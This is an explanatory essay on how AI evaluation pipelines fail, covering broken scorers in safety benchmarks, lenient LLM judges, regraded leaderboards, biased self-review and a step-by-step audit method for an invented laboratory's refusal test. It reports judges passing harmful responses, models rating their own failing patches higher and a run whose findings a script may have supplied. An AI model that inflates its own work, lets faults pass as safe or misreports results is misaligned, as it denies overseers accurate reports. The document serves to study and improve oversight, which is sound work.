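The second class concerns extracting answers from free text. On TruthfulQA, a pattern-matching rule found a usable answer in only 44% of Qwen's responses, and the code counted the other 56% as wrong. Qwen therefore couldn't have scored above 44%, even if every extracted answer had been correct. It scored 48.5% with the repaired pipeline, although the repair also changed which version of the questions it answered. According to Li and colleagues, format edits changed how often the rule found an answer, so part of the model's apparent sensitivity to format came from the rule. But according to their appendix, the code dropped an item from the comparison if either version of the answer was unparseable. If so, parse failures would have shrunk the sample instead of causing the difference.

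In the third class, the scorer doesn't follow the benchmark's own method. The team found three such faults:

- CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The loading code marked the stereotypical sentence as the correct answer, so Mistral's score of 0.99, which looked like excellent fairness, meant that it had nearly always chosen the stereotype.
- One version of TruthfulQA lists the correct options first. A model that tends to choose the first option gets a high score, and Qwen got a perfect 1.000 in an early rerun.
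- The ToxiGen scorer compared the probabilities of two label words, but it requested only the 50 likeliest next tokens. Neither word was usually among them, so the code fell back on the commoner label.

Li and colleagues may go too far in interpreting the 0.99 as a maximal preference for stereotypes. The loader seems to have put the stereotypical sentence first every time, so a habit of choosing the first option would have produced the same score. Mistral scored 0.67 with the benchmark's published scoring method.

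The team introduced the ToxiGen fault while repairing the silent no-ops. Format and semantic edits then changed the score by exactly zero, while attribute edits changed it by 0.2 because they changed the right answer. The formula above would have given a ratio of 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, making ToxiGen look highly sensitive to toxicity. The correctly repaired scorer gave ratios of 8.2 and 11.2. The team noticed the fault only when they looked at the probabilities behind individual scores.

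The fourth class is a statistical error. To estimate uncertainty, the old code recalculated the result on many random samples of the data, but it sampled the original and edited items separately, which broke the link between each question and its edits. The evidence for the effect of this error is the weakest in the paper, because it comes from a third model that the team had dropped and includes no before-and-after comparison on the same data.

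The fifth is a misreading that no change to the scorer can fix. BBQ tests social bias partly by swapping the groups of people in a question, and a fair model should give the same answer after the swap. Qwen's score didn't change, which gives a ratio of zero. A zero would suggest a broken test on a benchmark such as ToxiGen, but on BBQ it could mean that Qwen is perfectly fair, or that it was guessing, since its score of 34% is close to chance on questions with three options.

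### Six checks, and why nothing passed them all

Li and colleagues turned these faults into six checks that a result must pass before they call it "confirmatory".

| Check | Requirement | Status in their code |
|---|---|---|
| Edits and answers get through | Under 20% of edits leave the scorer's prompt unchanged, and any pattern-matching rule can parse at least 95% of answers | Partly in place |
| Better than a trivial baseline | The original score beats guessing by at least two standard errors | In place |
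| A usable denominator | Format or semantic edits change the score by at least 0.02 | In place |
| Paired uncertainty | Each item stays with its own edits during resampling | In place |
| Stated purpose | The report says whether a good model's score should change or stay the same | Proposed |
| No damage from repairs | After each fix, someone inspects the scorer's output and adds a test that fails on the old code | Proposed |

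None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark qualified as confirmatory. Three were ineligible. Both models were ruled out on CrowS-Pairs because the edits changed a field that the scorer didn't read, and Mistral was ruled out on BBQ because of the benchmark's purpose. Another three relied on scorers that nobody had compared with human judgement. One of these scorers detected refusals on XSTest with ten text patterns, much as the invented laboratory's keyword rule does. Two more combinations failed a numerical check. The last two, both on TruthfulQA, passed all of the team's checks, and Li and colleagues called them "exploratory".

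No result could have counted as confirmatory, because a confirmatory result has to pass all six checks and the team had only proposed the last two. The count of zero is therefore not evidence about the quality of the five benchmarks. Li and colleagues say this plainly, but readers could still easily misquote the paper as having found five safety benchmarks invalid.

Even the two exploratory results need checking. Attribute edits on TruthfulQA changed both models' scores by exactly 1.000, the largest possible amount. With 200 items and three edits each, the score appears to have flipped in all 600 comparisons. Either every answer from each model switched between right and wrong when the question was reversed, or the code reversed the answer key while the models kept choosing the same options, which would mean they ignored the edit. Li and colleagues report removing an earlier version that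 reversed the labels and warn that a large change could come from an undetected fault in the scorer, but they don't discuss these two values.

Seven of the ten combinations changed verdict after the repairs, but this result comes from one team's code, two small models and a list of faults that the team doesn't claim is complete. Outsiders can't yet check it, because the team had not released the promised code and item-level results when it published the paper. Li and colleagues want other auditors to publish a similar history of their own mistakes.

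### Judges that run and still get it wrong

A live judge may give bad verdicts even when the surrounding code has no faults. LoCoMo, a widely cited test of long-term memory, asks questions about long conversations and has GPT-4o-mini compare each answer with an answer key. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports errors in both the key and the judge.

The auditors found that 99 of the 1,540 answers in the key (6.4%) were wrong. One requires the car model "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and a caption describes a red sports car. That name appears in a search string that the memory systems never receive. Another 24 entries attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

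Penfield Labs concludes that a perfect system could score at most 93.6%, which would be true if the judge were strict. To test this, the auditors wrote a deliberately wrong answer to every question, on the right topic but without the right details. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. (No whole number out of 1,540 gives that percentage, but 966 out of 1,538 does, so two verdicts may be missing.) By contrast, the judge rejected about 89% of answers with specific mistakes, such as a wrong name or date.

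The difference between those two rates can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer. A system that answers 60% of questions correctly and makes specific mistakes on the rest would score about 64%. A worse system that answers 50% correctly and is vague about the rest would score about 81%. If two systems are equally vague, though, the judge shrinks the gap between them but leaves them in the right order, so Penfield Labs overstates the problem when it says that score differences smaller than 63 points can't be interpreted.

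The audit includes no statement of interests. A firm that sells memory software would gain from discrediting a benchmark on which its competitors do well, so readers should rely on what they can verify. Penfield Labs has published its scripts and its list of 99 errors, and anyone can compare an entry in the answer key with the conversation.

Safety judges have had less scrutiny of this kind. In *The Benchmark You Cited Might Be Wrong*, Failure-First, a project that tests models with adversarial prompts, had seven small open models grade 20 responses, ten of them clear refusals and ten clearly harmful. Six models graded all 20 correctly, and the seventh, Nemotron-3-nano, got four wrong. It excused a script for sending threatening messages, citing extensive warnings that the response did not contain.

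A perfect score on this test is only weak evidence, because a judge that missed a quarter of clearly harmful responses would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. The harder cases also matter more, since few evaluators would disagree about an outright refusal. Failure-First reports a kappa of 0.32 between graders on ambiguous responses from its own evaluations, well below what most researchers would want. It doesn't report how many ambiguous responses it used or how it chose them, and selecting cases for ambiguity will itself lower agreement.

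The same article reports a kappa of 0.126 between a keyword classifier and LLM grading on 1,989 responses. Failure-First takes this as confirmation that keyword rules are unreliable, but the figure shows only that the two methods disagree, not which was wrong. A person would have to read some of the disputed responses to find out. This would be worth doing for the refusal test, because three-quarters of its verdicts come from the keyword rule and are not checked afterwards.

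*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it compares LLM judges with expert grades. The RAND study tested five ways of instructing a judge, with five language models, on four sets of responses. One set came from HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, and the others covered essays and biology. Giving the judge a single complete rubric worked best, reducing the average distance from the experts' grades by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into separate criteria, generally did worse.

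A judge can be close to the experts on average across the whole scale and still put many responses on the wrong side of 0.5, so average distance isn't quite the right measure for the refusal test. The RAND study also found that the best judge did as well as non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost, but that comparison came from a small pilot on essays and biology, so it doesn't show that an LLM can replace people in grading safety. Dev and colleagues themselves urge benchmark developers to validate their judges against subject experts before using them.

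### UK AISI's model of grader error

If an LLM judge and a person disagree, the judge may be erratic, consistently too strict or too lenient, or biased towards certain models. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* notes that LLM judges tend to give higher grades to models from their own family and can prefer longer answers. An ordinary agreement score such as kappa combines all of these problems into one number.

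Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a statistical model that separates them. It treats each grade as the sum of several effects, including who graded the response and which model wrote it. A simplified version for the refusal test is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*G* + β₂*M* + β₃*GM*

where *p* is the probability of a "safe" verdict, *G* is +1 for the judge and −1 for a person, and *M* is +1 for the new model and −1 for the old one. The left side is the log-odds, a scale on which effects can be added without pushing a probability above 1 or below 0.

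The coefficient β₁ measures how lenient the judge is compared with people. If people mark 80% of the responses safe and the judge marks 90%, the log-odds are 1.39 and 2.20, and β₁ is half the difference, about 0.41. β₂ measures how much safer the new model is than the old one, after allowing for the judge's leniency. β₃ shows whether the judge is more lenient towards one model than the other, as it might be towards a model from its own family.

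A judge that is equally lenient towards both models usually won't change which one looks safer, but it can still lift an unsafe model above the 95% release threshold. A judge that favours the new model also makes the comparison between the two unreliable.

For scores from 1 to 10, Dubois and colleagues keep the same sum of effects and add estimated boundaries between neighbouring scores. This avoids assuming that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. They can also add response length, to test whether the judge rewards long answers, or allow for differences between graders. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each effect, with a probability attached, which is useful when people have graded only about a hundred responses.

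One of their examples shows that an agreement score can mislead. Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people and LLM judges was below zero, or worse than chance, but the people consistently gave higher scores than the judges. Alpha rose substantially when the researchers removed each grader's average strictness. A laboratory can make this adjustment for a judge that is always too strict, but it won't help with one that is erratic.

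Dubois and colleagues also describe a convention of ignoring differences between graders of up to about 0.18 on the log-odds scale. This limit is too loose for the refusal test, because a shift of 0.18 lowers a safe rate of 95% to 94.1%, which is nearly the whole one-point allowance.

*Skewed Score* uses only simulated data. It shows that its method can recover known kinds of bias, but it doesn't measure the bias of any real judge. The method also needs accurate labels for what produced each grade. If the invented laboratory entered its 50 default verdicts as the judge's, the model would estimate that the judge was extremely lenient, although the judge had never graded anything.

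### A repaired grader and a score of 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers using the papers' code and data. In December 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively solved it. Their account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, distinguishes two causes of the rise in the model's score.

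The model had scored 42% with the team's own scaffold. When the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it with Claude Code, a scaffold from the model's developer, it scored 78%, and none of that increase came from the grader. Carlini also reported several grading errors, and correcting them raised the score to 95%.

As a precaution, the team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around the results. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had no width, so the grader wrongly rejected answers that differed only in rounding. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the grader accepted only one interpretation. One task was impossible because a dataset was no longer online.

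These grading paths had existed since the benchmark was created, but the best agents at the time scored around 20% and seldom produced the nearly right answers that would have exposed the faults. A grader that worked well enough on weak agents may therefore be untested on the kinds of answers stronger agents give.

The percentages on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard imply that Opus 4.5 passed 35 of 45 tasks before the correction and 42 of 44 after it. That is a gain of seven, but the announcement says that the team graded eight tasks as correct, so one of them may have passed already. The announcement describes a review of tasks the agent had failed, which can only raise a score, and doesn't mention a similar search for undeserved passes.

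The leaderboard also shows a manually corrected score, 95%, for Opus 4.5 and no other model. The second entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has 62% from the automatic grader, so the gap between the two scores reflects different grading as well as different models. Comparing the automatic scores, 78% and 62%, is fairer, though the same grading errors may have lowered the stronger model's score more.

Hugging Face, which hosts open models, dealt with a similar problem by regrading every model on its Open LLM Leaderboard. In 2024 a user asked why the chat version of a Qwen model had scored so much lower in maths than the base version. SandInTheDunes, in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, quoted someone who had read the raw answers and found correct ones marked invalid. The maintainers replied that such models didn't follow the format of the worked examples in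 the prompt. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the company later wrote a better maths grader and used it to regrade all 3,751 models ever submitted.

### Tests for each state

Most of these faults would have shown up in tests that take an afternoon. The table applies them to the refusal test.

| Test | Correct result | What a wrong result reveals |
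|---|---|---|
| Send known harmful and harmless responses through the live judge | The right verdicts, with the judge's real replies in the log | The path works only with a stand-in, or the judge makes gross errors |
| Submit an empty response | "No answer", in a separate count | Nobody planned for this path, or the default is wrong |
| Force errors: a rejected call, a timeout, a reply without a number | "Ungraded", and no final percentage until someone resolves it | A failure can become a verdict |
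| Count the responses on each path | 150 from the keyword rule, 50 from the judge, none from the error handler | A path that should have run didn't |
| Read a sample of graded responses from each path | A person agrees with the verdicts | The path runs but grades wrongly |

Counting responses by path is the easiest of these. In the broken run, the counts would have been 150, 0 and 50, and anyone who saw the zero would have known that the judge had graded nothing. The counts also give the parse rate. Li and colleagues require 95%, which is sensible as a general rule but too low for this laboratory, whose original model passed with one response to spare. At 95%, two of the 50 judged responses could be unreadable, which is enough to change the decision.

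For tests with a definite right answer, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a reference solution for each task, to prove that an agent can complete it and that the grader will pass a correct solution. According to the article, a task is usually broken if a leading model fails it in every one of many attempts, such as 100. An audit of Terminal-Bench, for example, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place.

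A grader that is too generous can pass every known-good answer, so the reviewer also needs known-bad answers, including plausible mistakes. LoCoMo's judge would have seemed adequate to someone who tested it only with wrong names and dates. For the refusal test, the bad examples should include a response that opens with an apology and then gives the instructions, since the keyword rule will probably mark it safe. For tests of agents, a useful known-bad case is an agent that does nothing, which exposed the faults in τ-bench.

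When people read a sample of graded outputs, how they choose it matters more than its size. In the broken run, 20 of the 200 verdicts were wrong. A reviewer who read ten of the 200 responses at random would have a 34% chance of seeing none of the mistakes. If she read ten at random from the 50 that the keyword rule hadn't settled, the chance would be 0.3%. She should also read some responses that scored close to 0.5.

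A test with a fake judge is fast, free and repeatable, so a team can run it after every code change. It is also the easiest way to force a rare error. But it is a mistake to have no other tests. Sending twenty known responses to the real judge before each evaluation would cost very little and would have caught the five-token limit at the first call.

A stand-in is more useful if its output resembles the real judge's. The laboratory can save a few dozen real replies, including any that are long, oddly formatted or incomplete, and replay them in its unit tests. It should collect new ones whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt, because a new judge might return "Score: 0.9" where the old one returned "0.9".

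If a call still fails after a few retries, the code can mark the response as ungraded and carry on. The laboratory can then rescore the ungraded responses before it publishes a percentage. Stopping the whole run at the first failed call would be excessive, particularly for agents that work for hours.

The ToxiGen fault shows that a grader needs the same tests again after every repair. A new unit test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. If it passes on both, either the test doesn't cover the fault or the fix is in a file that the scorer doesn't use.

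## Reviewers who come to the work without its history

The programmer who made the refusal test's error handler return "safe" explained in a comment that one bad call shouldn't stop the run. People who remember that problem see the line as the solution, while a reviewer who has never heard of it sees a failed call producing a "safe" verdict and asks why.

Authors can miss flaws because of their history with the work. Early decisions anchor later ones, so a team that has settled on a cut-off of 0.5 may argue about 0.45 without asking whether the judge's scores mean anything. Authors also tend to favour their own work, and language models similarly tend to favour text they have generated. A model that reviews its work in the same session is also hampered by a long context. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) estimates that a working session often exceeds 50,000 tokens, while the finished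 piece and a review prompt come to about 5,000. Song also cites research in which models did worse as their input grew.

The history is also useful. Suppose the laboratory once sent all 200 responses to the judge, found that it marked some plain refusals as harmful, and added the keyword rule to stop this. A newcomer who finds the rule crude might suggest removing it, which would bring back a fault the team had already fixed. Because she can't tell a deliberate compromise from an oversight, some of her findings will be false alarms, and if there are too many, the builders will stop reading them.

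### The same work, judged as one's own or as someone else's

With language models, researchers can keep the work the same and change only whose it appears to be. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Attribution Bias*, using patches that models had written for real software bugs. The models rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10, both in the session that had produced it (in the same reply or a later one) and in a new context, where it appeared to come from the user.

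Models rated patches more highly in the session where they had written them, and the inflation was larger for patches that failed their tests, so the ratings became less useful for telling good patches from bad. The chance that a randomly chosen working patch was rated above a randomly chosen broken one was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in a later reply in the same session and 0.89 in the reply that wrote the patch. Because 0.99 is nearly perfect, it is unlikely to hold for subtler faults.

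This bias arose when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, not when the model was only told that it had written the patch. Opening a new session changes the patch's position in the conversation. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran a similar comparison on the correction of errors. Tsui placed the same mistake, such as "the answer is 3" for one plus one, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The "blind spot" is

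1 − *P*(own) / *P*(user)

where *P*(own) is how often the model reaches the right answer when the mistake is in its own reply, and *P*(user) is how often it does so when the mistake is in the user's message. Across 14 open models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. This is easy to misread as the share of errors that models miss. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes and has a blind spot of 64.5% recovers from 28% of its own.

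The 64.5% average also comes from planted errors and from models that don't reason before they answer. When Tsui moved models' own uncorrected errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which Tsui treats as a lower bound on the errors they had the knowledge to catch. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and in the others, adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3%. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the average is a poor estimate of what a new session would gain today.

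Reasoning largely removed Tsui's effect but not the one that Khullar and colleagues found, probably because the tasks differ. Tsui's models were continuing an unfinished answer and could still change course, whereas the models in the study by Khullar and colleagues were rating a finished patch. Reviewing grading code is more like rating a patch, so the second study is the better reason to open a new session.

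### The Cross-Context Review experiment

Song tested whether a model finds more errors when it reviews work in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 30 artefacts: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in all, such as a function counting Saturdays as business days. The same model reviewed every artefact three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

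| Condition | What the reviewer could see | F1, current version |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-context review | The artefact only, in a new session | 28.6% |
| Single self-review | The full history | 27.1% |
| New session with the original prompt | The artefact and the request that produced it | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | The full history and the first review | 21.7% |

F1 combines precision, the share of findings that match a planted error, with recall, the share of planted errors found. Cross-context review had a precision of 31.5% and a recall of 27.1%. In a typical review, the model listed four or five problems, which included one or two of the five planted errors.

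The fresh review had a robust lead over a second self-review in the same session, but the experiment doesn't establish that it is better than a single self-review. The second self-review produced more findings than the fresh review (5.5 per artefact against 4.5), but only 21% of its findings were correct. This supports opening a new session for a second review.

Fresh reviews found 48% of factual errors, but only 19% of omissions and 13% of errors about whether something would work in its intended environment. These low rates are a concern for evaluation pipelines, where a reference file that nobody committed is an omission and a judge whose provider rejects every call is an environment fault. Fresh reviews found more of the critical errors than the second self-review did (40% compared with 31%), but nearly the same share of minor errors.

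The scoring method may account for some of the low scores. An automatic matcher paired findings with planted errors by location and shared keywords, so it counted any genuine flaw that nobody had planted as a false alarm. The reviews in the new sessions were also in English, while the artefacts, the answer key and the original session's reviews were in Korean. The model may reason better in English, but the matcher may give English findings too little credit, and Song can't say which effect is larger.

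The errors were also planted, which may have weakened the effect being tested. The programmer had a reason for the error handler that made it look sensible. A planted error probably has no such justification in the session's history, so same-session reviewers had less to mislead them than they would with their own mistakes.

### What the second version disclosed

The first version of the paper made stronger claims, giving single self-review an F1 of 24.6% and reporting that cross-context review beat all three alternatives. While auditing the records for the second version, Song disclosed that 92% of the finding descriptions in the third run of single self-review appeared verbatim in the script that wrote the result files.

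One possible innocent explanation is that a coding assistant collected the findings and pasted them into a script to save them. But the script might instead have supplied findings that no review had produced. The records don't include the model's raw output, so nobody can tell which happened, and Song excluded the run.

That run had made self-review look worse. If three runs averaged 24.6% and the remaining two average 27.1%, the excluded run scored about

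3 × 24.6 − 2 × 27.1 = 19.6%

and removing it reduces the lead of cross-context review from 4.0 percentage points to 1.5.

To see what this does to a significance test, take the paired *t*-test, which compares the two conditions artefact by artefact. Its statistic is

*t* = *d* / (*s* / √30)

where *d* is the average lead and *s* is the standard deviation of the lead across the 30 artefacts. For a *p*-value below 0.05, *t* has to exceed about 2.05. A lead of 4.0 points is therefore significant if *s* is below 10.7 points, but a lead of 1.5 needs *s* to be below 4.0. Replacing one false finding with a correct one moves an artefact's F1 by about 21 points in a single run, or 7 points in an average of three. A standard deviation below 4.0 is hardly realistic with scores that coarse.

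| Cross-context review compared with | First version, run 1 only | Second version, across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Second self-review | *p* < 0.001 | Adjusted *p* = 0.004 |
| New session with the original prompt | *p* = 0.004 | Not significant |
| Single self-review | *p* = 0.008 | Not significant |

The first version's tests were valid but used only run 1, a third of the data, so excluding run 3 doesn't change them. The second version tests the averages across runs and applies Holm's correction, which raises *p*-values to account for the number of comparisons.

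Under Holm's correction, excluding a run can also affect a comparison that never used it. The method multiplies the smallest of three *p*-values by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. For example, invented values of 0.001 for the second self-review, 0.02 for the single self-review and 0.03 for the session with the prompt become 0.003, 0.04 and 0.04, all significant. If the exclusion raises the single self-review's value to 0.4, the session with the prompt now has the second-smallest value, so its 0.03 is doubled to 0.06. It is no longer significant, although none of its reviews changed.

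Song had also used fresh sessions to review the draft of the paper. One session found 15 errors, and another found wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 references. The suspect run still reached the first version, because the sessions were checking the manuscript and not the script that contained the evidence. A fresh reviewer of an evaluation needs the raw outputs, the code and permission to run it, because they can't tell where the numbers came from by reading the report, however carefully.

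### Auditors that trust the author's account

Even in a new session, a model can pick up the author's view from the material under review. Papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, include a checklist on which authors state, for example, whether they have shared their code. *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, a bachelor's thesis by Opritoiu (2026), tested whether Gemini 3.0 Flash would check such statements or simply accept them.

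In ten papers, the checklist included a false claim that there was a link to the code, and the model quoted the checklist as evidence in eight of them. In another ten, the false claim was that the paper described its computing hardware, and the model relied on the checklist in five. The prompt had instructed it in capital letters not to accept the authors' answers. This made its explanations more critical, and its yes-or-no verdict was right in 24 of 30 cases (ten of which had truthful checklists), but it still quoted the checklist. Only deleting the checklist from the file stopped this. An older assistant built on GPT-4 had a similar weakness. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) raised the scores it gave on 14 of 15 questions by having another model rewrite the authors' justifications, without changing the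 papers.

Opritoiu also asked the model to predict the outcome for 40 papers that other researchers had already tried to reproduce. The model could read the papers but not run their code. It predicted 14 outcomes correctly, a poor result given that always answering "partial success" would have got 23 right. It predicted outright success for 21 of those 23 papers. This was a small student project on one model, so the exact rates may not carry over to other auditors.

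An evaluation project contains many statements like those on a checklist. The team may claim in the README that it tested every grading path, and the comment beside the error handler describes a fault as a precaution. Since a warning in the prompt didn't work for Opritoiu, the laboratory should remove such statements from the copy the reviewer sees first.

Some developers already restrict what a reviewer sees. Bernstein's *Fresh-context review gate* documents a check in software that manages coding agents. After an agent finishes a change, a new session receives only the specification, the changed lines and the test output, and returns "pass", "fail" or "questions". The software blocks the change unless the result is "pass", and it treats an unreadable result as "fail", which is a safer default than the invented laboratory's. It also stops if the author's transcript appears word for word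 in the reviewer's prompt, but it would not catch a paraphrase.

The documentation describes how the check works but gives no measurements of how many faults it catches. The material selected for the check would cause problems for the refusal test. The three unit tests passed even though the live judge couldn't grade anything, so their output would falsely reassure the reviewer. A list of changed lines also leaves out any file that Git ignores, including the reference file.

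### AI and human reviews of the same papers

If a new session of the same model has limits as a reviewer, a laboratory might add models from other companies. The best evidence on how much variety this brings comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read each paper's supplementary files and code.

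The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, against 48.2% for the human reviewer they rated highest on each paper. On correctness alone, however, all three models scored lower than that reviewer, at 82% to 86% compared with 92%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and most of those were correct.

The AI reviewers also repeated one another. Kim and colleagues compared each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another. Both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two people.

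That sevenfold gap is partly due to the human reviews listing more criticisms. Two AI reviews, averaging 4.2 criticisms each, give about 18 possible pairs of criticisms, and 21% of those is nearly four matches. Two human reviews, averaging 8.8 each, give about 77 pairs, and 3% of those is a little over two matches. If each criticism matches at most one other, two AI reviewers share most of their criticisms and two people share about a quarter of theirs. By this rough calculation, the gap is closer to threefold. The AI reviewers also had the same instructions and a limit of five criticisms, which may have led them to choose the same obvious ones.

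Models from three companies gave less varied criticism than three people would have. Together they made only 46% of the specific points the human reviewers raised. When a panel of AI reviewers agrees that there are no problems, its agreement therefore deserves less confidence than one would expect from the number of reviewers.

The scientists' comments describe 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. The most common, with 54 of 260 comments, was not knowing a field's norms. GPT-5.2, for example, complained that a particle physics paper lacked the detail outsiders would need to repeat the analysis, but an expert explained that particle physics collaborations normally keep this material internal. An outsider might still object to that norm. In another 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that the AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. We would expect a reviewer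 who doesn't know the work's history to make these mistakes, and experts in the field made fewer of them.

The models' strengths included checking statistics and reading code. One scientist was impressed that a model had compared a paper's equations with its source code, and admitted not doing this regularly because it takes so long. These skills suit a review of grading code, but the study covered physics, biology and health research, so its percentages may not apply to evaluation pipelines.

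### Whether a new session counts as independent

A new session of the model that wrote the grading code is only a partly independent reviewer, because it runs on the same trained network. The table compares it with three alternatives.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer leaves behind | What may still hide a flaw | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session of the same model | The conversation | The same habits and gaps in knowledge | A cheap second look at code and arithmetic |
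| Different model | The conversation and the trained network | Habits common to many models | Faults the first model tends to make or accept |
| Outside engineer | The conversation, the model and the builders' machine | Little knowledge of the subject being tested | Running the pipeline from a fresh copy |
| Domain expert | The conversation and the model | Assumptions common in the field, or no time to read the code | Checking verdicts, thresholds and human baselines |

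A new session is worth using because it removes a bias that researchers have measured. But if it finds no faults, the value of that result depends on how many it would have missed.

Suppose there is an even chance that the refusal test contains a serious fault, and a new session would find such a fault 40% of the time, as Song's fresh reviews did with critical errors. If it doesn't find one, the chance that a fault is there falls only to

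(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

A second new session that also finds nothing lowers this chance from 37.5% to 26% if its misses are unrelated to the first session's. If it misses exactly the same faults, the chance doesn't change. Two sessions of one model are probably somewhere in between, so ten sessions don't give a laboratory ten independent opinions.

Using a different model as the reviewer should help, but it is uncertain how much. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes between a model checking its own answers, those of a model in its own family, and those of a model in another family. A laboratory should say which of these it used, since a smaller version of the author's model may have much the same habits. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at rejecting wrong answers when they were its own. GPT-5 also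 had the most trouble with Gemini's wrong answers, so some of those errors may just be hard to spot, which weakens the case for using a different model. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models, could not identify the errors in the stronger models' answers. A weaker reviewer from another company may therefore be a worse choice than a strong one from the same company.

None of these studies tested outside engineers, so the case for using them rests on reasoning. An engineer who copies the project to a clean machine and runs it will notice that the reference file is missing if she looks for the comparison instead of trusting the word "pass". A model with access to a clean machine could do the same, so much of the engineer's advantage comes from where she runs the code. She is also harder to steer than a session whose instructions the builder wrote, and she can refuse to sign a report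 that leaves out her findings.

A domain expert can find faults that neither the engineer nor the model would recognise. If the judge gives a low harm score to a response that describes a workable chemical route in unfamiliar terms, the code will run without error and only a chemist will see the mistake. But the chemist may never read the error handler. For the refusal test, a sensible minimum is a new model session with the code and permission to run it, plus an expert who reads a sample of the judge's verdicts. An announcement that relies on an independent review also needs a reviewer from outside the laboratory.

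The fresh reviewer should write down her findings before she hears the work's history from its builders. She can then ask them about each finding, and they can clear up false alarms by explaining what they had already tried.

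## How audits of evaluations are run and published

Suppose the invented laboratory asks an outside engineer to check its announcement that a new model is "100% safe". Nobody has noticed yet that the provider rejected all 50 calls to the judge and the error handler marked those responses safe. If the engineer reads the code in no particular order, she may collect dozens of complaints without learning which ones affect the score. Working in a fixed order helps her avoid this.

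### An audit in ten steps

1. Fix the claim under review. She writes down the exact statement ("all 200 responses were safe, so the model meets both release conditions") with the model version, the run and the date. Otherwise the laboratory can answer any finding by saying that it meant another run.
2. Obtain the code and outputs. She asks for the version of the code that produced the score, the 200 responses and the full log, and she lists anything she doesn't get.
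3. Rebuild the pipeline from a clean copy. She uses a machine that has never held the project and follows only the written instructions. The release check passes here without comparing anything, because Git left out the reference file.
4. Trace one item by hand, from the prompt to the final percentage. A response that the keyword rule didn't settle is the best choice, because it goes through the most code. Where the log should contain the judge's reply, she finds an error message.
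5. Rescore the saved responses. She starts with the original code, which should give 100% again. If it doesn't, she needs to know why before she changes anything. She then corrects the token limit and gets 90%.
6. Test the grader on responses whose correct verdicts she knows, including an empty one.
7. Vary the thresholds across a range she chose in advance, to see whether the release decision depends on them.
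8. Rank the findings by their effect on the score and on the decision.
9. Let the builders reply by a date that both sides agreed at the start, so that silence can't delay the report.
10. Publish the findings, the reply and whatever readers need to check both.

Auditors should vary their own thresholds too. Li and colleagues recalculated their verdicts on ten combinations of model and benchmark, trying three values for each of three thresholds, and none of the verdicts changed. But a stricter value for one threshold, outside the range they tried, would have changed the verdict on at least one of the two results that had passed every check in use.

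The engineer corrects each fault separately for the ranking. In this example, she has also found three responses that apologise and then comply, and the keyword rule marked all three as safe.

| Finding | Safe responses after correcting only this | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Failed judge calls count as safe | 180 of 200 (90%) | The model fails |
| Keyword rule accepts three harmful responses | 197 of 200 (98.5%) | None |
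| Reference file missing from the project | 200 of 200 (100%) | The comparison with the earlier model never ran |

Correcting all the faults gives 177 safe responses, or 88.5%. Their effects add up here because the faults concern different responses. If two faults affected the same response, adding their effects would count it twice, so a report should also give the combined figure. The missing reference file has the smallest effect on this score, but it could let a much worse model pass next year. A ranking should therefore also state what each fault could do in a later run.

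### Auditing with less access

Many reviewers don't get both the code and the outputs. If they have only the code, they can still run the grader on their own examples and measure a trivial baseline. If they have only the outputs, they can write a new grader, read a sample and recalculate the total score.

An auditor who has only the published report can check its arithmetic. For example, a score of 96.3% can't come from 200 responses, because each one is worth half a percentage point. She can also calculate a confidence interval, compare the report's text with its tables, and send new requests to the model if it is public. She may find mistakes this way, but she can't confirm that the pipeline was sound.

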